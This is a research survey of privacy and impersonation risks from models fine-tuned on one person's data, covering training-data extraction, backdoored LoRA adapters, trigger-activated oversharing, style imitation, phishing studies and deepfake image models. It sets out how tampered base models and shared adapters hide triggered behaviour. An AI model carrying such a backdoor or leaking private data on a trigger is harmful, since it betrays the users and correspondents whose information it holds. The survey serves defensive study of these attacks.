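The researchers tried to extract 500 texts of each kind from Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning. The attacker supplied the first fifth of each text. The personal details included addresses, phone numbers and passwords.

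| Fine-tuning method | News summaries: untampered | News summaries: tampered | Personal details: untampered | Personal details: tampered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 93 | 177 | 8 | 32 |
| Adapter | 6 | 18 | 0 | 5 |
| Adapter on a compressed base model | 5 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

The fine-tuning method mattered more than the tampering. A tampered model fine-tuned with an adapter leaked fewer personal details than an untampered model with all its weights fine-tuned. The choice of method affected membership inference less. Even with adapters, tampering raised the AUROC on the data containing personal details from 0.69 to 0.77.

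Repeated details leaked far more. From a tampered model with all weights fine-tuned, the attacker extracted 245 of the 500 personal details when each occurred five times in the training data, and 430 when each occurred 15 times. Rashid and colleagues give no matching figures for an untampered model. Repetition also greatly increased leakage in the untampered models of the Enron phone-number experiment, so tampering can't be the only cause.

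Tampering had a negligible effect on quality with adapters, where perplexity on the data with personal details stayed within about 2% of the untampered model's. With all weights fine-tuned, perplexity rose from 9.15 to about 11, which is 20% worse, though the researchers call this effect negligible too. Someone who fine-tunes only one model would probably not notice even the larger increase, because they have nothing to compare it with.

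### A base model that repeats its training requests

An attacker who has no text resembling the subject's can use a different method. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained base models to repeat requests from their training data when given a secret instruction. Before release, the models repeat the supplier's own requests. This behavior survives fine-tuning, after which they repeat the victim's requests instead.

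The researchers tested four models with 3 to 32 billion weights, each fine-tuned on 5,000 pairs of requests and answers. In the most successful realistic case, the attacker recovered 76.3% of the requests word for word using only the model's text output. An attacker who knew how the requests began recovered up to 94.9%.

An untampered model also repeats some of its training requests when asked. Llama-3.1-8B scored 30 without tampering and 82 with it on a 0-to-100 scale of how closely the best of ten outputs matched a real request. Its score on a standard knowledge test was 60 without tampering and 61 with it, so general testing would not reveal the problem.

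Under Panza's recipe, these requests are summaries of the subject's emails. For an AI double trained on conversations, they are messages other people sent to the subject, so the attack could reveal what those people wrote.

The attack relies on a training setting that makes the model learn to predict the requests as well as the answers. Zhang and colleagues note that this setting is the default in several popular training tools. A home user can usually change it, which should remove most of the danger from this attack with little downside. The change wouldn't protect the answers from a similar attack aimed at them.

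### Training updates that contain the text

In federated learning, a service trains a shared model without collecting users' data. Each user's device trains on local data and sends the server an update, a list of suggested changes to the model's weights. In *MineGrad*, Sami, Sen and Güler (2026) showed that a malicious server can design the model so that these updates reveal the data.

An update depends on the text that produced it. Suppose y₁, y₂ and so on are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens of a text inside the model. In the attack, each column of the adapter's update is then roughly a weighted sum,

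g = α₁y₁ + α₂y₂ + …

In an ordinary model, many tokens contribute to each column, which makes them hard to separate. The server sends out a base model and a starting adapter that make one α in each column much larger than the others, so that a different token dominates each one. Because the server chose the weights, it can work out that α and divide the column by it to recover the token.

With texts of 16 tokens and rank-4 adapters, recovery was perfect or nearly perfect for three of the four models tested, and somewhat worse for the fourth. An earlier attack, DAGER, needs the rank to be at least as large as the total number of tokens, so it fails on almost any real email. Recovery fell for longer texts and when one update combined many texts, dropping from at least 98% of the tokens with eight texts to between 42% and 52% with 64. The main experiments used small models that sort text into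 categories, such as news topics, so the results do not directly measure what a server could recover from someone training a large email assistant.

A user could notice this attack because the tampered model doesn't work properly. But the attack needs only one update to succeed, and phones often train overnight while nobody is watching.

### What the attacker needs after the subject has trained

| Study | Needed before training | Needed during or after training |
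|---|---|---|
| *PreCurious* | Text similar to the subject's | The finished model's loss on chosen texts |
| Rashid and colleagues | The texts, or their openings | Loss for membership inference, or text output for extraction |
| Zhang and colleagues | No data from the subject | Text output from many queries |
| Sami and colleagues | Control of the server and the model it sends out | One training update |

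Someone who trains a model on their own computer, uses it only for drafts and never shares it provides nothing in the last column. The tampered base model may memorize more of their emails, but the supplier can't retrieve them. (Software that comes with the model could send files out directly, but then the attacker wouldn't need the model.)

If the subject lets the model answer emails automatically or puts it on a website, the supplier can get text from it by writing to it like anyone else. They normally can't see the loss, so they can't run the membership tests above. Extraction is still possible, but it takes many queries. Recovering 76.3% of 5,000 requests requires at least 3,815 outputs. A limit on replies per sender would slow this down but might not stop an attacker who wants only a few messages.

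Stealing the adapter would remove both obstacles. Rashid and colleagues also mention an attack by Feng and Tramèr in which the tampered base model stores training examples in its weights, so that someone who later obtains the weights can recover them. Sharing a single-person model publicly is therefore riskier if the base model came from an unknown source. *PreCurious* recommends downloading models only from trusted sources, checking the link for misspelled names, and not relying on the training settings in a tutorial.

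### Hidden behaviour in a shared adapter

People can combine several adapters on one base model, so the subject might add someone else's adapter for coding or calendar work to their own email adapter. *LoRA-as-an-Attack! Piercing LLM Safety Under The Share-and-Play Scenario* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether such an adapter could be useful while also containing a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular topic.

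Researchers started with two adapters for Llama-2-7B, one for coding and one for mathematics, and trained each further on a small number of harmful examples. One version answered questions about Joe Biden negatively. Another inserted the word "Amazon" into answers about OpenAI.

| | Clean adapter | Tampered adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Coding: positive tone about Biden (0 to 100) | 73 | 30 |
| Coding: answers about OpenAI that mention Amazon | 0% | 85% |
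| Mathematics: positive tone about Biden (0 to 100) | 76 | 32 |
| Mathematics: answers about OpenAI that mention Amazon | 0% | 92.5% |

The tampered adapters were about as good at their advertised tasks as the clean ones. On the coding test, the clean adapter solved 19.8% of the problems and the two tampered versions solved 22.0% and 19.4%. A user who tested a tampered adapter only on code would have no reason to distrust it.

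This attack can harm someone who trains at home, because the supplier doesn't have to contact the model again. An ordinary email on the right topic activates the behaviour, and the result goes out under the subject's name. Someone who can replace files on the subject's computer could presumably tamper with the subject's own adapter in the same way.

The hidden behaviour was concentrated in the mathematics adapter's changes to the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. When the researchers removed those changes, mentions of Amazon fell from 92.5% to 35% and the mathematics score did not fall. But a user would have to suspect the adapter before trying this, and removing the same changes from a clean adapter might damage it. In an adapter trained on one person's data, those layers may also contain much of what the model learned about that person.

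### When harmless training makes a model indiscreet

An assistant with access to someone's inbox and calendar has to judge what it can share with whom. For example, it can mention a doctor's appointment to a spouse but usually not to a client. In *Privacy Collapse*, Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning can weaken this judgement even when the training data contains no privacy violations and nobody has tampered with the model. The leaked facts come from documents or stored memories the assistant can access at the time, so they need not be in the weights.

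The main test was PrivacyLens, a set of 493 scenarios. In one, a bank manager asks an assistant to send his son insights on savings for a school project, and the assistant finds a customer's large account balance in the manager's notes. The model must say whether including the balance would be acceptable. A second test, CIMemories, gives the model a detailed personal profile and checks whether the messages the model writes reveal anything inappropriate.

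In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned six models (Llama-3-8B and five from OpenAI) on 3,000 invented office conversations. In one version of the conversations, the assistant used whatever information it could find without asking, and in the other it asked for permission. After training on the first version, GPT-4o-mini's PrivacyLens score fell from 84% to 2% and Llama-3-8B's from 72% to 25%.

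These figures probably exaggerate the risk from harmless data, because the prompt used to generate the first version included explicit instructions to write replies that crossed boundaries while seeming helpful. The permission-asking version was also harmful for some models. Goel and colleagues describe its effect as under 1.5%, but their detailed results include drops of 10 to 16 percentage points for three of the six.

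The results for ordinary data sets are a fairer guide. The table shows the change in PrivacyLens score relative to the original model.

| Training data | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about emotional experiences | −24.3% | −20.4% |
| The same, with an invented user's demographic profile added | −33.3% | −22.1% |
| Customer support conversations | −17.1% | −18.9% |
| Code that prints its internal variables | −20.2% | −18.8% |

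GPT-4o-mini fell from about 84% to 64%, a relative drop of 24.3%. Training on school mathematics had no measurable effect, so fine-tuning doesn't always cause the problem. Scores for general knowledge and for refusing harmful tasks hardly changed after training on the emotional or customer support conversations, so the usual tests wouldn't detect the problem.

PrivacyLens asks a yes-or-no question and counts only refusals to share as correct. Random answers would score about 50%, so a score of 2% means that the model almost always said yes. The test can't show whether the model lost the ability to judge what is private or became more inclined to agree with anything. CIMemories avoids this problem by checking written messages, and its average score dropped much less after training on the boundary-crossing conversations, by about 15%. In one example, the original GPT-4.1 wrote a neutral request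 to change projects, while the fine-tuned version told the team lead about the user's "licensing situation", a reference to a suspended professional licence.

Personal email has much in common with the data that caused the damage. The most harmful training examples the researchers found were of people describing their feelings and getting sympathetic replies, which is how many people write to friends. Removing the worst 10% of examples reduced the drop from 24.3% to 14.9% for GPT-4o-mini and from 20.4% to 11.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. But nobody in these experiments trained a model on one person's correspondence, and the tests with ordinary data used OpenAI's models instead of one that people can run at home.

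An attacker could also cause this carelessness deliberately. The researchers trained four models to overshare only when a request began with a certain marker. The models behaved normally without the marker, so they would have passed a privacy test. Someone who published such a model could make another person's assistant reveal facts from its inbox without extracting anything from the weights. They would need to get the marker into a request, for example by emailing an assistant that replies automatically.

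The effect did not appear when the researchers put up to 256 examples of overly helpful behaviour in the prompt without changing the weights. This is a reason to prompt an AI double rather than fine-tune it if it has access to private documents. Another option, which these experiments did not test, is to fine-tune a model only for style and let an unmodified model decide which facts to pass to it.

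## Studies of how well a model imitates and predicts one person

An impersonator doesn't need to extract data from a single-person model, because the model is made to write like its subject. Anyone who steals such a model, or trains one on emails they already have, can try to pass for the subject. How well this works depends on whether they need to fool a person or software. A colleague reads an email once, with some idea of how the subject writes. Authorship verification software statistically compares the style of two texts to estimate whether they have the same author, and is usually used after someone has raised a doubt.

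A model fine-tuned on one person's data might also help an attacker predict what that person will say or do. Prediction is a separate ability from imitation, and a model that sounds exactly like someone may still predict their choices poorly.

### Emails judged by acquaintances

Nicolicioiu and colleagues studied impersonation by asking volunteers to fine-tune Llama-3-8B on their own emails. Each volunteer made two models, one from 80% of their archive and one from 75 randomly chosen emails. An acquaintance who knew the volunteer's writing then marked each of 20 emails as credible or suspicious. Five were genuine, five came from each fine-tuned model and five came from the untuned model. The acquaintances knew that a computer had written some of the emails, but not how many.

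| Emails marked suspicious | Author 1 | Author 2 | Author 3 | Author 4 | Author 5 | All | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 24% | 11% to 43% |
| Model trained on 80% of the archive | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 28% | 14% to 48% |
| Model trained on 75 emails | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 32% | 17% to 52% |
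| Untuned model | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 64% | 45% to 80% |

Each percentage is based on 25 emails, so the intervals, calculated here with Wilson's formula and assuming independent judgements, are too wide to establish that the imitations are as credible as real emails. The full model's emails drew suspicion only once more than the genuine ones did, but the difference between the true rates could be anything from 20 percentage points in the model's favour to 28 points against it. Reliably detecting a real gap of four points would take about 1,900 emails of each kind. The evidence that fine-tuning helps is stronger, because the untuned model's suspicion rate was 36 points higher than the full model's, with an interval of 10 to 62.

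The judgements weren't independent, however. Five of the seven suspicious emails from the full model belong to the first author, whose acquaintance rejected every one. For the other four authors, the acquaintances suspected 2 of 20 imitations and 5 of 20 genuine emails. So the imitation failed completely for one person and worked very well for four, and the average of 28% hides this. The sample is closer to five cases than to 25. It may be smaller still, since two of the volunteers judged each other. (The paper describes three pairs of volunteers but gives results for five authors.)

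The study made the models' task easier by basing each instruction on a real email, so the content of each generated email was something the author had wanted to say. An attacker has to invent the content, and a wrong detail can reveal that the email is fake however good the style is. But the warning made the readers more suspicious than people usually are, which is presumably why they doubted a quarter of the genuine emails.

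### Telling one colleague from another

In a separate study, people who knew two authors tried to match emails to the models that wrote them. Each of the three trials used 24 requests, and four models answered each request. Two models were trained on the authors' emails, and a third on those of Jeff, an Enron employee whom none of the participants knew. The fourth was untuned Llama-3-8B with access to retrieved emails. The researchers removed all names. Participants identified the untuned model's emails 87% of the time, those from Jeff's model 78% and those from the two authors' models about 64%.

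Nicolicioiu and colleagues compare the 64% with the 25% expected from random guessing among four models. That comparison is generous, because an evaluator who can rule out Jeff and the untuned model would be right half the time by guessing between the other two. Against that 50% baseline, the first trial shows clear recognition (77%), the second shows some (62% and 66%), and the third is no better than chance (54% and 45%). The two authors in each trial also knew each other, so they may write alike.

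Automatic scores separate the models more sharply than readers do. Each model's MAUVE score was between 0.6 and 1.0 on its own subject's emails and close to zero on everyone else's. Readers evidently miss much of what the metric detects. The metric's sensitivity hardly helps the victim of a forgery, who seldom has to choose between two colleagues and only has to notice that an email sounds wrong.

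### How much text an imitator needs

To find out how little data is enough, the researchers trained models on 25 to 150 emails from each of seven people and compared them with models trained on the full archives. They measured style with MAUVE and wording with BLEU, which counts the runs of one to four words that a generated email shares with the real one.

With 25 emails, the average BLEU score was 90% of the full model's, and MAUVE was about 85%. With 75 to 100 emails, BLEU matched the full model's, while MAUVE was still rising. Many people have 25 emails from a colleague in their inbox. But human readers were shown output only from the 75-email model, so only the automatic scores support the claim that 25 emails would be enough to fool anyone.

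The small models also trained for 11 passes over sets of 25 or 75 emails and nine over sets of 50 or 100, compared with the usual five. If the subject trains a model on a small archive this way, a door code that appears in only one email is repeated nine or 11 times during training, and the extraction experiments suggest that this repetition makes the code easier to recover.

### Imitations judged by software

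Most studies that use software to judge imitations give a general model a few samples of someone's writing in the prompt, without changing the model's weights. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six models this way on 400 ordinary authors. Each model received five samples of an author's writing and a summary of another text by that author, then had to write that text in the author's style. Verification software compared the result with the real text.

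| Share accepted as the author's own | With five samples | With no samples |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 95% to 97% | 93% to 94% |
| Enron emails | 96% to 97% | 85% to 86% |
| Online forums | 50% to 66% | 49% to 57% |
| Blogs | 17% to 21% | 8% to 10% |

The pass rate for emails was high even without samples of the author's writing. A model that had seen none still passed 85% of the time (last column), and samples added only about 11 points. The software was probably responding largely to the topic, since the imitation and the real email had the same content.

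A second test shows the effect of the samples more clearly. Wang and colleagues had a program pick, from 150 people, the five most likely to have written each email. The five included the right person for 27% to 29% of the imitations written without samples, 56% to 62% of those written with samples, and 80% of the genuine emails. The samples therefore closed more than half the gap between the imitations and the genuine emails. Giving the models ten samples instead of two made little difference.

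Zeng and Nini (2026), in *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods*, removed the advantage of shared content. They had GPT-4o rewrite a text by someone else in the target's style, using four prompting methods that ranged from a single sentence to a procedure in which the model planned, drafted and voted on several versions. Six verification methods then compared the result with the target's real writing. The researchers converted each method's score s into a log-likelihood ratio,

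LLR = log [ Pr(s | same author) / Pr(s | different authors) ].

A positive value is evidence that the target wrote the text, a negative value is evidence against this, and a value near zero is inconclusive.

The values were overwhelmingly negative for emails, text messages and tweets. The results were least certain for emails, and one of the six methods, AdHominem, mostly gave values near zero. The elaborate prompts worked no better than the simple one. Two methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected real texts by other people. Zeng and Nini attribute this partly to people reusing their favourite words and constructions, while GPT-4o varied its vocabulary more than any of the people it imitated.

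Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate 100 product reviewers, chosen for their consistent styles. They gave each model three of a person's reviews (about 2,100 words) and asked for a review of a different kind of product. They then used software that turns each text into a list of numbers and attributes two texts to the same author if the distance between their lists is below 0.2648. Every pair of genuine reviews by the same person passes this test because of how the researchers chose the reviewers.

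Gemini 3 Pro passed 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5%, Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%, and GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about one in ten reviews by unrelated people would pass, so most of the models did worse than people who weren't trying to imitate anyone. Gemini succeeded mainly by copying. Under the simple prompt, its reviews contained 743 sentences identical to ones in the samples, while the reviewers' own reviews repeated each other only 58 times. A prompt that forbade copying barely changed Gemini's behaviour.

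For five of the six models in the study, authors whose own reviews were more alike were easier to imitate. Having an unusual style made no clear difference. Someone who writes every work email to the same template is therefore probably an easier target than someone whose tone changes with the recipient.

Software judges can also be fooled by more strategic attacks. Gupta and Ishihara cite Alperin and colleagues (2025), who used open models to attack verification systems this way and succeeded in up to 78% of their impersonation attempts. Mikros (2025) reviews the field in *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* and concludes that imitations can still be told apart from genuine writing, but that the differences are shrinking.

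### Where the results really conflict

Readers in the Panza study accepted most imitations, while verification software in a separate study rejected most. Both findings can be true because the studies differed in how the imitator used the samples and in whether people or software judged the result.

| | Readers who know the author | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on one person | Suspected 28% to 32% of emails, against 24% of genuine ones | High MAUVE scores, but no authorship verification |
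| Prompted with samples | Picked out the untuned model's emails 87% of the time | Mostly rejected, unless the imitation shared the real text's content or copied the samples |

The real disagreement is within the bottom right of the table, where the software accepted about 96% of prompted Enron emails in one study and rejected most of them in another. The difference in content explains most of this disagreement. Zeng and Nini also hid topic words from half of their methods, so those methods had to rely on grammar and function words.

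None of these studies ran authorship verification on text from a model fine-tuned on one person, although that combination matters most here. Zeng and Nini left out fine-tuning because of the data and resources it requires. Panza's results weaken that reason considerably, since 75 emails and a single graphics card are enough to fine-tune a model.

A fine-tuned model would probably pass more often than a prompted one. Prompted models fail partly because they don't repeat themselves the way a person does, and fine-tuning raises the probability of the phrases a person repeats. When Nicolicioiu and colleagues asked for an email about free afternoons, the untuned model opened with "I hope this email finds you well" and ran to a long paragraph. The model fine-tuned on a volunteer called David wrote two plain sentences and signed off with "Best regards", as David does. GPT-4o's style scores were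 near zero even with a volunteer's whole email history in the prompt. Its wording was fairly close to that of Panza, the fine-tuned model, with BLEU scores of 0.24 and 0.19 against Panza's 0.31 and 0.22.

Gemini's copying is a reason for caution about this prediction, because a fine-tuned model might also score well by reproducing whole sentences from its training data. It makes no difference to the recipient of a forged email whether the familiar phrases were learned or copied. But a model that passes by copying also leaks its training data, so anyone who runs this test should count the output sentences that match the archive.

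Software that rejects forgeries is also used only after a message has been delivered. Zeng and Nini recount the case of a man who murdered his wife in 2012 and then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He copied her frequent use of semicolons, but forensic linguists later saw that he used them for a different grammatical purpose. Such an analysis can help someone show that they didn't write a message, but by then the recipient may have made the payment it requested. A digital signature would let the recipient verify the sender when the message arrives, regardless of its style.

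### Predicting a person's answers

Most attempts to predict individuals also use a prompt. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They gave a language model one person's full transcript at a time and had it answer questions as that person. The questions came from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of attitudes.

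The model given a person's interview matched that person's real survey answers 68.85% of the time. When participants retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated 81.25% of their own answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a normalized accuracy of 0.85, the study's best-known result. A model given only a person's demographic details reached 0.71, so most of the 0.85 could be reached without an interview.

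In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) used survey answers to build simulated individuals, which researchers call digital twins. About 2,000 people answered more than 500 questions each. The twins predicted withheld answers with about 72% accuracy, while the people themselves reached about 82% on a retest. The ratio between these figures is nearly the same as in the interview study.

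Accuracy of this kind is a poor measure of how well a model captures what is particular to one person. If 75% of people would accept some offer, a model that predicts "yes" for everybody is right 75% of the time without using any information about individuals. A better measure is the correlation across people between predicted and actual answers, which is high only if the model predicts higher answers for the people who give them. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) tested twins in 19 new studies. Their accuracy was 75%, no better than that of models given only demographic details, and the correlation with the real people's answers was about 0.2. Detailed personal data did raise the correlation, so the twins captured some individual differences, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only 4%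 of the variation between people.

None of these twins was made by fine-tuning a model on one person's data. The closest evidence on fine-tuning is the OPPU citation test, where personal adapters also gave only a small gain, of 2.4 percentage points. An email archive may also be worse for predicting someone's opinions than an interview designed to bring them out, though it is surely better for predicting how they answer a client.

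### What an attacker could do with a prediction

An attacker could rehearse a fraud on a model fine-tuned on the target's data, testing 20 versions of a message and sending only the one that worked best. Earlier attempts would not change how the model responds to later ones, and the failed versions would not alert the target.

The benefit depends on the correlation ρ between the copy's reactions and the target's. Suppose both follow bell curves across the possible messages. Picking the best of K messages by the copy's reaction then improves the target's expected reaction by

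ρ · m_K

standard deviations, where m_K is the average maximum of K random draws from a standard bell curve. For K = 20, m_K is about 1.87. Take a target who would fall for one in ten of the attacker's messages. With a perfect copy, the chosen message would succeed about 88% of the time, since that is the chance that at least one of the 20 would work. With ρ = 0.2, it would succeed about 18% of the time.

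Even a poor copy might nearly double the success rate if it ranks messages for one person as well as the twins ranked people on one question, but nobody has shown that it does. A general model with no personal data could also filter out the clumsiest messages, so a fair test would count only the copy's improvement over that model.

The attacker could instead use the model to answer as the target, for instance when a bank or an employer asks questions to verify identity. Suppose the check asks five questions about opinions and habits, compares the answers with those the target gave two weeks earlier, and the chance of a match on each question is independent of the others. At the rates in the interview study, the copy would match all five answers 15% of the time and the real person only 35% of the time. If the check allows one mistake, the copy passes 50% of the time and the person 76%. Any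 version strict enough to stop the copy would lock out most customers. Such questions are therefore a bad identity check even against today's mediocre copies. Questions about facts, such as an old address, test what the model has memorized, and a single-person model may do much better on those.

### Personalized phishing

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to open a malicious link or give up information. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) measured how often people actually clicked a link in an email. In the control group, 12% clicked, compared with 54% of those who received an email that AI had researched and written without human help. Emails written by human experts also had a 54% click rate. The study had 101 participants in four groups, so each percentage is based on about 25 people.

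In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing emails on about 7,700 recipients as part of a university's security training. Their system searched the web for each person's email address, built a profile from the results and wrote a message to fit it, for about three cents per email.

| Type of email | Recipients who clicked |
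|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% |
| Personalized by a language model | 10.0% |
| Personalized by a human | 24.2% |

These rates are far lower than those from 2024, and the human writers still did clearly better. The field test's size makes it the better guide to what happens in an organization. Even so, an attacker may accept less effective emails if they can send thousands at three cents each. People with a small or moderate amount of information online had the highest click rates, so having little online does not protect someone.

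*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) used social media posts instead. The researchers generated almost 18,000 emails from 200 public Instagram profiles and found that 10 to 15 posts per person gave a model enough to work with. The researchers sent none of the emails. Seventy people who were not the targets rated a sample for suspiciousness from 1 to 5, and the generated emails averaged 2.75, compared with 4.44 for real phishing emails. Sood reported on the study in *AI can turn your Instagram posts into scam that know a little* (November 2026).

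The comparison is biased in favor of the generated emails because the real ones came from a database of reported phishing, so somebody had already recognized them as fraudulent. The same raters gave harmless business emails from the Enron archive a score of 3.11, which suggests that people find almost any stranger's email somewhat suspicious out of context. The raters also could not know whether the personal details were true. The typical generated email mentioned 17 to 50 names, places and other specifics. Only one or two of these came from the target's profile, and the model made up most of the rest.

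A real target would notice some of those inventions. Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Persuasion*, had 180 US workers rate phishing emails that GPT-4o had written about their own jobs. The emails had four levels of detail, from the workplace alone to a named coworker and a shared project. With each added level, the odds that a participant said they would open the link rose by 28%. From the lowest level to the highest, that multiplies the odds by about 2.1, which would turn a 10% chance into 19%. But participants said that wrong details, vague details and requests through an unusual channel made them suspicious. They also knew the emails were simulated, so the study measures what people say they would do.

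All four studies gave a general model facts about the target in a prompt. None fine-tuned a model on data from the target or from a colleague whose voice the target would trust. Their click rates therefore show that an attacker can already achieve a good deal without a single-person model, but they don't measure how much such a model would add.

Fine-tuning on one person's data would most likely help an attacker by making the sender more believable. In an exploratory analysis, Francia and colleagues found that emails from a named person who mentioned a real coworker did better than emails from a department. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues cite an older experiment in which using the target's social network raised the success rate from 16% to 72%. A fine-tuned model could imitate a colleague's writing style and, if it has memorized the relevant emails, include true details about shared work.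 To measure the effect, researchers could send the same request, with the same facts, in a general model's style and in the style of a consenting colleague. The exchange should continue for several replies, since a familiar style probably matters more once the target starts asking questions.

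## Reports from single-person models in use

People have published tens of thousands of image models that each generate images of one real person. Researchers can count them, see whom they depict and check how often they are downloaded, so these models are the largest body of evidence on single-person models outside the laboratory. Models of one person's writing usually stay private, and the evidence on them comes mainly from press reports about AI doubles, few of which appear to involve fine-tuning.

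### Downloadable models of real people

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) gives the most detailed count of these models. It covers Civitai, a website where people share image models and tag them by subject. By December 2024, uploaders had tagged 34,439 models there as "Celebrity", and these had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Uploaders had labelled 80% of them as LoRA adapters. One user had uploaded 975 of the models, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had contributed only one. The 100 most popular models accounted for slightly under a tenth of the downloads, so demand extends well beyond a few celebrities.

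After an initial check, the researchers counted every model with this tag as a model of a real person, so the total may include some that aren't. They were stricter with a second set of 15,349 models from Civitai and Hugging Face, a larger site for sharing AI models of all kinds. This set included only models with the name of a popular base model, Stable Diffusion or Flux, in their titles, and excluded those with few downloads. The researchers read the names and descriptions and judged that 2,083 models depicted a real person, 96% of them women.

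Many of the models seem intended for sexual images. In the first set, 14.5% also had the tag "sexy", and some descriptions mentioned training on explicit pictures. For ethical reasons, the researchers generated no images, so they can't say how realistic or explicit each model's output is. The download figures don't show how many images people made, since someone can download a model and never use it, or use it thousands of times.

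Making such a model takes little data. Some creators wrote that they had used as few as 20 photographs, and according to one video tutorial, training an adapter takes 15 minutes on a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. Hawkins and colleagues reported these figures without testing them. Fewer than 20 photographs are probably enough, since Yao's adapters needed only three to six to draw a face that recognition software could identify.

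Most of the people depicted are actors, musicians and other public figures, but 1,165 models in the first set also had an Instagram tag. At least one depicted someone with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found 16 models whose developers said they had trained them on the depicted person's social media posts. One developer had collected material from four of the person's accounts. The subjects had posted the training data themselves, so the developers didn't need to steal it.

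Civitai let users offer virtual currency, which they could buy with real money, for content they wanted. *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes* (Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer, 2026) examined 4,847 of these requests from October 2023 to January 2025 and found 323 that asked for content depicting a real person. These disproportionately targeted female celebrities. A person with no technical skill could therefore commission a model of someone else.

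### Copies that survive a ban

In May 2025, Civitai banned models of real people. The technology news site 404 Media reported in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. In an update to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), the Oxford researchers wrote that the ban would remove all the models in their study from Civitai.

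Users organized to save the models, and by July they had uploaded more than 5,000 to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited publishing content without the consent of the people represented. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) also found a brief rise in links to such tools on 4chan, an anonymous forum, in July and August 2025. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the ban pushed some of the sharing there.

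Two newer counts, one by Wang and colleagues and the other in *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026), are much lower than the Oxford study's. The latter paper studied a 4chan board where people request sexual images of others.

| Count | Where and when | How the researchers found the models | Models of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawkins and colleagues | Civitai, to December 2024 | The uploader's "Celebrity" tag | 34,439 |
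| Wang and colleagues | Eight sharing sites, to May 2026 | Keyword searches, then an AI model that read the descriptions | 935 |
| Cui and colleagues | Links on one 4chan board, January to March 2026 | Links to adapters that their publishers described as sexual | 864 |

These figures do not show that the number of models fell from 34,439 to under 1,000. Wang and colleagues searched for 99 words associated with prohibited content, such as "NSFW" and "nudify", and kept only models whose descriptions openly advertised a prohibited use. They could easily have missed a model titled with just an actress's name. They call their total a lower bound, although it also counts different versions and copies of the same model separately. Cui and colleagues saw only what people linked to on one board in 41 days. Finding out how many models the ban removed from circulation would require searching for the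 34,439 original files one by one.

Both newer studies did find that deleted models remain available. An archive site lists models from other sites and links to backup copies. Wang and colleagues found prohibited models of all kinds there, of which 997 (12%) had already disappeared from Civitai. Cui and colleagues found that 63% of the sexual models that 4chan users linked to on the main archive had disappeared from Civitai. Most of these depicted specific people, which Civitai had banned, so the higher figure probably better reflects the survival of identity models that people actively seek.

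The same would presumably happen to a text adapter if a thief posted it. The file is only a few megabytes, and each site can remove only its own copy. Fewer people would want an adapter trained on a private person's emails, so there would be fewer copies, but a single copy would be enough for a determined enemy to use.

A person who agrees to share an adapter may still have it used in ways they didn't agree to. In *LoRAShield*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) consider a person who publishes an adapter of their own face for harmless portraits. Anyone who downloads it can combine it with a second adapter made for violent or sexual images. The researchers used Civitai's own image generator to produce harmful images from shared adapters, despite the site's content rules.

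### Private people and the single photograph

Almost all the sexual adapters of specific people on the 4chan board depicted female celebrities, but 55.8% of the 24,105 sexual fake images and videos that Cui and colleagues identified there depicted people who were not celebrities. They counted anyone with more than 10,000 followers on one platform as a celebrity, so the others were mostly private people, such as acquaintances of the person making the request.

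An AI system sorted the targets and was right for 88 of 100 test images. If all its errors were in one direction, the true share of private people could be as low as 44% or as high as 68%. Private people are therefore clearly a large share of the targets, but may or may not be the majority.

The difference arises because newer tools can work from a single photograph, without training a model of the person. Fine-tuning still helps with celebrities, who have many pictures online and many downloadable adapters. SDXL, the base model for many of those adapters, produced 36% of the fully synthetic images of celebrities and 18% of those of other people. The choice of model differed much less between celebrities and other people for video, where a program can animate one photograph.

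Counts of identity models therefore greatly understate how many private people are at risk from sexual fakes. A defence against fine-tuning on someone's photographs would also fail to prevent much of this abuse. Text imitation may be developing in the same way. A general model can already imitate someone's writing to some extent from a few samples in a prompt, though the imitation studies found that fine-tuning copies style better.

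### A chief executive's double

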